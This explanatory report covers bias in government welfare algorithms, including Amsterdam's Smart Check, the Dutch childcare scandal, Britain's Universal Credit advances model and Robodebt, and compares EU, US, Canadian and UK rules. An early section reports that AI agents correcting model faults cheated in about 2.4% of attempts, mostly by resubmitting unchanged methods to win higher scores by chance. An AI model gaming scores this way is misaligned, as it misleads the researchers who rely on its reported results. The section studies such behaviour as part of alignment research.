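Bad measurement can also cause overcorrection. In the earlier lending example, the tester measured a gap of 100 points when the true gap was 40. A lender that adjusted its approvals to offset the measured gap would create a new bias in the opposite direction.

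### AI agents that correct measured faults

Once good tests for a bias exist, AI agents can do much of the work of reducing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten faults in small open models, including social bias, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

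The researchers scored each method by the percentage it closed of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, while a method that failed to improve either one would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

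Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 60% of the gap for social bias and between 26% and 96% for the other faults. For all ten faults, the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to a larger model. The improvement did not carry over when agents worked with just one test, so a developer who corrects a bias using a single benchmark may improve only that benchmark's score.

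The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults they worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. Running five agents for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, at roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the hardware for training. About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts were included in the reported results.

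Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it isn't known whether later training would bring the faults back.

If nobody has measured a fault, the agents have no score to improve. Before researchers tested language models for dialect bias, an agent could have raised a model's scores on tests that mention race while leaving the dialect bias in place. Developers might then have believed they had solved the problem.

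*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns of a more serious version of this, in which automated research convinces people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even without deliberate sabotage by the agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives some evidence of the difficulty from three projects at Arcadia Impact. The scores that agents tried to raise often failed to measure the real aim, and researchers who read the agents' long logs often formed wrong impressions.

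Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new faults and building tools that turn a few examples of a fault into a full test. Both would help, but someone still has to notice the first examples. As corrections become easier, organisations should put more effort into finding biases and checking that the tests measure the right thing.

### Putting past decisions right

A repaired model does not find the people whom the old one harmed, reopen their cases or pay them compensation.

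In the earlier monitoring example, the system makes about 190 wrong decisions across both groups in the 19 weeks before anyone detects the gap. No test can show which of the first group's errors are the 38 extra ones, but the organisation doesn't need to know, because it should correct all 190 errors, whichever group they affected.

Checking all 7,600 decisions from those weeks by hand at £20 each would cost £152,000. A cheaper way is to run the repaired model on the original inputs, if the organisation has kept them, and review the cases where its output differs from the old model's. This misses any error that both models make, so staff should also check a random sample of the remaining cases. They should contact anyone affected by the errors they find instead of waiting for appeals, and waive any deadline that has passed.

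Reversing a decision is fairly simple when it only delayed a payment, because the organisation can pay the money with interest. It is harder when the decision allocated a limited number of places. Without the bias in the healthcare software, Black patients would have had about 288 more of every 1,000 places. The patients who received those places did nothing wrong and may have come to rely on the care. A hospital could add places instead of taking theirs away, but this costs money and can't undo the harm to someone whose illness got worse during a year without a place.

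Compensation is the main remedy left when the harm can't be reversed. The right amount is often uncertain. For example, a person whom a biased model denied an interview might not have got the job anyway. One approach is to pay for the lost chance. If one in five people interviewed gets the job, and it would have paid £10,000 more than the work the applicant found instead, the lost interview was worth about £2,000. The organisation and its supplier should agree who will pay before they start using the system, so that the people harmed don't have to wait while they argue about it.

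Wrong decisions also spread to other records. The tax office may have shared its flags with other agencies, and its engineers may be using them to train the next model. Staff need to send corrections to every agency that received a wrong flag and fix the labels in the training data, or the next model may learn the same bias.

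## What happened when governments looked for bias in their own systems?

Amsterdam's city government tested a welfare model for bias and corrected it, then found a different bias when it used the model on live applications. The city abandoned the project and let journalists examine the whole process. Elsewhere, faults in public systems harmed people for years before anyone in authority acted, or officials found a bias and did not disclose the results.

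### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share finding errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025, and the Pulitzer Center also published their main article as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

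The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could easily follow. The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved.

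The city also planned for human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. The entry also lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights.

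One group the city consulted, the Participation Council, said in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed year of birth and some other variables in response, but the project continued.

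For the first realistic test, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few governments do before they replace people with software, and found that caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

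### Which gap did the city try to close?

These figures depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
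| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

That choice can hide a disparity among applicants who did not need investigating. Dividing the second row by the third shows that they made up about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones. If the city had equalised its measure perfectly, at 15% of each group, the model would have wrongly flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating (15/40.3) and 28% of the Dutch ones (15/53.0). The non-Dutch applicants among them would still have been about a third more likely to face an investigation.

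The team reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The team did not try to correct any other gap. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened this gap. The city didn't know this because it had not looked at whether applicants had children. In its register entry, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

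### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The biases reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

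The city's summary of its evaluation, on its research site Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants.

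"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the pilot's results on bias, because the pilot was small. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, or 10%. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, which is four times as many applications as the pilot covered.

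The model flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data had merited an investigation, while caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data scores ordinary applicants far too high. Suppose that half the training cases and 5% of real applications need investigating, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The city flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, which in the training data means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among real applicants the odds are 19 times lower, so a person with that score has only a 6% chance of needing an investigation. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

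Outsiders know these details because the city immediately answered a public records request with its code and documents. Privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. They had to trust the city not to alter the numbers, though they saw no sign that it had. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

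Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed with the decision the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Neither the city's summary nor the journalists' articles mention any remedy for applicants whom the pilot needlessly referred to investigators.

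### Did the safeguards work, or should the project never have begun?

Some think the safeguards worked. The city set its conditions in advance, measured the results itself and stopped after 1,600 applications, when it could have kept screening every applicant for years. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, was uneasy about stopping because applicants went back to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had just measured.

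Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the city had used every recommended tool and still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. Before the pilot he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected to judging people by data on how others had behaved. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

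Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty to demand. Groot Wassink required the city to rule out unintended discrimination. Hilde Weerts, who wrote *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that measures of fairness are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because so much depends on how an organisation uses a system and whether people can appeal. In an interview with Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts added that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has occurred. If so, neither a model of this kind nor the caseworkers could meet Groot Wassink's requirement.

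The safeguards worked well for detecting bias and stopping the system, but poorly for predicting what would happen. The register entry's claim about equal treatment proved wrong on live applications. The safeguards also didn't require anyone to answer the Participation Council's question of whether the likely benefit justified the experiment. If caseworkers flag 7% of 1,600 applicants, they send 112 people to investigators, and somewhat more than half of those investigations are needless. A perfect model would have spared about 60 people a needless investigation over the whole pilot. That is a modest gain for half a million euros, although the projected savings, had they materialised, would have repaid the cost within months. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more staff to talk to residents in person.

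Stopping the model left the older bias in place. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of a national scandal. The Dutch government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Officials often reclaimed the entire benefit over a small mistake, and many families fell into debt. The affair became public in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

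The parents were the first to know that the accusations were false, but their objections achieved little for years. Journalists and a few members of parliament then took up their cases. Each family knew only its own file, so the parents could not easily see that the authorities were treating people of foreign origin worse. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority published an investigation of how the tax service had used nationality.

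Better software would not have prevented most of the harm. A risk score can determine who gets checked, but officials decided what to demand from a parent who had left out a form, and judges upheld those demands for years. A later parliamentary inquiry, published in the state's Officiële Bekendmakingen (official publications), concluded that the branches of the state had seriously failed to protect people's legal rights over a long period. It also blamed members of parliament for helping to create the harsh fraud policy. The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full settlement.

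Other Dutch cases have since come to light. Journalists reported in 2023 that Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias. Weerts also cites grants for students living away from home, where checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background.

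### Britain's model for benefit advances

In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk. An employee reviews the high-risk ones and decides whether to pay.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found signs of bias in its fraud detection model early, but the details became public only later. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* dates the first public confirmation of the model to July 2022. The National Audit Office later reported that the department was checking the model's fairness every week because of some evidence that it picked out older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.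 An analysis from February 2024 found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this analysis became public only because Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a full assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer people in different groups to an employee, and how often the employee then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

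| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a higher referral rate for a group acceptable if that group's referrals are also correct more often. This was true for the youngest claimants, but not for people over 45 or non-UK nationals. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to keep using it while retraining it.

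These figures look worse by Amsterdam's measure, which is the share of a group that the model wrongly refers. That share is the group's referral rate multiplied by the proportion of its referrals that are wrong. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model wrongly referred them about 2.3 times as often. Amsterdam refused to start its pilot with a model whose ratios by nationality, on the same measure, were 1.3 and nearly 2.

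However, a referral in Britain usually does less harm than an investigation in Amsterdam. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and an employee then approved. Refused applicants can apply again, and the refusal does not affect their main claim. But the delay figure leaves out honest claimants whom an employee wrongly refused, and the department counts those cases as successes for the model.

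The department also sensibly sends employees a random sample of low-risk requests mixed with high-risk ones, and does not tell them which the model flagged. This lets it estimate how much fraud the model misses and makes it harder for staff simply to defer to the score. By this test, a high-risk request is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one from the mixed sample.

In its assessment, the department tested only age among the characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the people whom the model flagged had answered optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Trendall also reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years,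 by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The department has not said what the model cost. It also withheld 17 items of information from its public record of the model, on the ground that they could help fraudsters.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry into the model. The IMA explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied, based on classified information from the department, that nationality was not a risk factor. This answers only part of the concern, because other facts about a claim can act as proxies for nationality. The referral figures suggest that some did, at least until March 2025.

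### Idaho's disability budgets

The Idaho ruling that the Defense Innovation Board cited concerned a formula that set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who received care at home through Medicaid. In July 2011 officials changed the formula's variables and weights, and many budgets fell. Letters to the recipients gave the new amount but did not explain it, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. Courthouse News reproduced the recipients' complaint, which described cuts of up to 42%.

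The people affected noticed at once because they lost money they needed for their care, but finding out why took much longer. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, the state called its formula a trade secret. Recipients sued within months in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court ordered the state to disclose the formula and to restore the earlier level of services while the case continued. Experts then examined the formula and found the flawed data and statistical errors that the Defense Innovation Board later described.

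In March 2016, almost five years after the change, the judge ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. A settlement that year required a new system. It also promised recipients clearer letters, help with appeals and copies of their own assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

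Replacing the formula proved harder than obtaining the ruling. Idaho considered one assessment tool whose publisher required that Medicaid recipients not see the manual, and a judge ruled that this would violate their rights. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the court appointed an official in 2024 to speed up the work because the state still had no fair system. The court's early order helped recipients more than the promise of a better formula, because it restored their services within months, before anyone had established what was wrong.

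### Robodebt

Idaho's formula was simple compared with machine learning, and Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used it to look for welfare recipients who had not reported earnings. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If that person had truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits, the scheme would calculate a debt they did not owe.

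Robodebt used no machine learning, and an official could have found the fault by checking a few cases by hand. Recipients disputed their debts from early on, and lawyers took test cases to court. The government conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful, and later refunded or cancelled the debts of hundreds of thousands of people.

### Who noticed first?

| Case | First to notice | How long it took | What changed | What affected people received |
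|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, first model | The city's analysts | Found before live use | Reweighted training data | No investigation resulted from the test |
| Smart Check, live pilot | The city's analysts | A few months | The city ended the project | No reported remedy |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | About six years until it became public | The government resigned and began compensation | At least €30,000 each |
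| UK benefit advances | The department | Early signs within about two years, full results after about four | Decision to retrain | No reported remedy |
| Idaho disability budgets | Recipients | Months to a lawsuit, almost five years to a ruling | Disclosure of the formula, but no fair replacement by 2024 | Restored services |
| Robodebt | Recipients | About four years until the government conceded | The government ended the method | Refunds and cancelled debts |

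Affected people noticed wrong decisions about themselves, while officials with access to everyone's results found differences between groups. Outsiders can find such differences only if the agency publishes its results or somebody forces it to. In Rotterdam, journalists forced disclosure after more than a year of requests.

People received money or services as remedies when many had suffered large losses and had lawyers, journalists or politicians on their side. When officials found the bias themselves, the harm to each person was smaller, and nobody seems to have gone back to the people affected.

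Six well-known examples cannot show which method of detection works best. Scandals become famous because internal checks failed, so a list of them will make internal checks look bad. When an agency finds a bias in testing and fixes it quietly, there is no court case or newspaper story to study, and biases that nobody has noticed are missing too. These cases also come from rich countries with independent courts and rules on access to public records, and they all concern welfare, where people tend to find out that they have lost money. Much of the evidence about Idaho comes from the organisation that won the case.

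A fairer comparison would sample from a list of systems instead of starting with scandals. Britain's public register of government algorithms had 125 entries in April 2026, according to Trendall. Researchers could draw 30 at random and ask each agency whether it had tested the system for bias, what it found and what it did for the people affected. This would still miss systems that agencies have not registered.

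## What do the rules for public bodies require?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias largely because its officials chose to, while Rotterdam never tested its model. Several governments now require some checks. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies as well as public bodies and has the most detailed duties, though most of them don't apply yet. In the United States, federal agencies follow a 2025 memo, M-25-21. Canada has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish descriptions of their algorithms.

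| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US memo M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | Canada's directive | UK standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias before use | Yes | Testing, but no set comparison of groups | Yes | No, only describe the system and its risks |
| Record decisions | Automatic logs | No specific duty | Yes | No |
| Monitor in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop or correct the system | Yes | Yes | Backup plans for higher-impact systems | No |
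| Find people already harmed | No | No | No | No |
| Redress | Explanation and complaint | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Explanation and information on how to appeal | No |
| Position in December 2026 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | In force | In force | In force |

None of the four rules explicitly requires a public body that finds a bias to search its old decisions for the people it harmed. Those people have to come forward themselves, and many never do.

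### What the AI Act demands

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets welfare benefits, sorting job applications, and many tasks in policing, migration and the courts. The list would have covered Smart Check, but probably not the tax office's system, because the Act's preamble excludes administrative work by tax authorities from the law enforcement category.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a system's provider (usually its developer) to examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must then take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The Act doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so a provider could check precision and ignore false positive rates. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but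 the European standard on bias was still a draft in November 2026.

Providers must also build systems that log events automatically, and both they and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems the Act doesn't list what an entry must contain, so an organisation could comply without recording the threshold it used or what the caseworker saw.

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, such as when inspections produce data that later seem to justify them. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape its future inputs. A model retrained once a year may fall outside this article, but its developers would still have to check the new training data for the same problem under Article 10.

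Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the output, override it and stop the system safely. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias. Nobody has to show that these people catch errors.

After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. A public body that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, even if the bias behind it took 19 weeks to detect.

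Public bodies must assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them, and plan how people can complain. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's part in it. However, providers of most of these systems do not need an outside check of their work before release.

### Permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law forbids organisations from processing certain kinds of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Nationality, sex and age are not on the list. Amsterdam could therefore compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but would have needed an exception to compare ethnic groups.

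The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved the exception to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

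An organisation that uses the permission has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
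- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but two of them make bias harder to manage. An organisation that has deleted the data would have to collect them again to repeat the bias test after retraining a model. The ban on access by other parties could also keep out an independent auditor. The auditor could instead write the tests and have the organisation run them, as the journalists did with the city in Amsterdam.

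The organisations that gained the permission in 2026 do not have to use it. The tax office could compare ethnic groups if it met the conditions, but it could decide never to do so. The permission also does not supply missing data, and a lack of data kept Britain's Department for Work and Pensions from testing its model by ethnicity.

### Why most of the Act is not yet in force

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, as does Article 4a, so developers can start looking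 for bias before the high-risk duties require it.

The rules on monitoring, incident reports and explanations are not in the postponed sections. But they concern high-risk systems, which the postponed sections define, so they will probably have little effect until those sections apply.

A supplier that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for such systems if they are intended for public authorities. A supplier that finds a bias in one of these systems has a reason not to redesign it, because a significant redesign would bring all the duties into effect at once.

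Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction, arguing that it postponed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them. Both criticisms can be right, because the delay leaves people without the Act's protection for another 16 months and developers will face much the same work when it ends.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

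M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage their work. The memo defines a use of AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing, credit and employment.

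Agencies must follow seven practices for these uses. They must test the system before using it and write an impact assessment, then have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. They must also monitor the system for adverse effects, train the staff who operate it, and arrange human oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. Finally, they must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop using the system.

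The impact assessment must cover possible unlawful discrimination, but none of the seven practices includes comparing error rates between groups. The Biden administration's memo, which M-25-21 replaced, required agencies to check whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Without that check, an agency can test average accuracy thoroughly and still miss a bias.

Record-keeping rules are also weaker than in the EU. M-25-21 does not require logging and calls for traceability only "where possible". The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Relying on the output in a decision may create one, but agencies can destroy some of these records when they no longer need them or when a later document replaces them. So an agency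 might keep a signed refusal but destroy the AI summary that led to it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. Amsterdam's live pilot, which involved real investigations, might have qualified for this exemption. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone who never got the promised human review cannot rely on the memo in court.

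### A different meaning of "unbiased"

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples was an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, the same kind of failure that led Google to pause Gemini's images of people. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, explains how agencies must apply the order when they buy language models.

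The memo sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers must provide documents, such as a model card, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as a test with pairs of prompts on political topics.

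Suppose a tester asks a model for the best case for stricter gun laws and then the best case against them. The model is neutral if it does both equally well. This test compares viewpoints, whereas a test for unequal error rates compares people. To find the unequal false positive rates in the tax example, a tester needs a set of decisions about people, each person's group and the right answer in each case. The gun-law test uses none of this information. A model could write balanced essays and still favour one race when it sorts job applications, or sort applications fairly and write slanted essays.

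The truth-seeking principle concerns accuracy, but the memo doesn't require anyone to compare accuracy between groups. The neutrality principle covers only what developers do intentionally, so it leaves out unintended bias.

Agencies can therefore buy a model that meets the federal definition of "unbiased" even if nobody has checked how it treats different groups. If they then use it for a high-impact purpose, M-25-21 still applies. The order could also make suppliers wary of correcting a bias, because its list of objectionable ideas includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A cautious supplier might prefer not to have to explain an edit that makes a hiring model ignore race, even though such an edit is not obviously partisan.

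Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on applying the principles in its contracts. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Canada grades systems, Britain describes them

Canada's directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, depending partly on how long its effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. This is close to Collingridge's advice to be most careful with mistakes that are hard to undo. A system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Every level except the lowest requires review by outside experts or others with suitable expertise. The directive also requires departments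 to test for unintended biases and publish the completed questionnaire.

The department scores its own system, which can affect the result. A system with a score above 50% is on the third level. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the system's score falls by 15%, so a system at 55% drops to about 47% and moves to the second level. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department earns the points for having them, whether or not they work.

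The British standard requires far less. Departments must describe what a tool does, how it influences decisions, what data it uses and what risks they have identified, but they don't have to test for bias or fix anything. Journalists and charities can at least learn from a published record that a system exists and whom to ask about it. But departments can withhold details, as the Department for Work and Pensions did for its fraud model.

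Both countries were slow to publish. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 British records in January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became compulsory for departments. The register had 125 by April 2026. In Canada, researchers had listed about 300 federal uses of automation and AI by April 2024, but the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Not every use on that list makes decisions about people, so the true shortfall is smaller than the gap between those two figures.

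### Have American agencies complied?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the AI Act's high-risk duties, but American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69% because it uses a higher total for 2024. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

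That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because agencies began publishing these inventories in January, before the April deadline, and a blank field doesn't prove that nobody did the work. Some agencies caught up. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered the reporters.

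Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, published its updated inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several unexplained changes. The border agency reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact and deleted its earlier entries on safeguards. The immigration agency moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the rules.

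The same agency also retired two high-impact tools. Since 2019, one had scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened résumés. The deadline may have prompted this, but the department gave no reason.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in the Department of Energy's inventory, for a document search tool that the department didn't consider high-impact. Agencies could avoid the rules more easily by deciding that they did not apply. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, they did this for 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. Brookings matched uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label and eight had gained one. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies argued that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

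### Does human review make a system low-impact?

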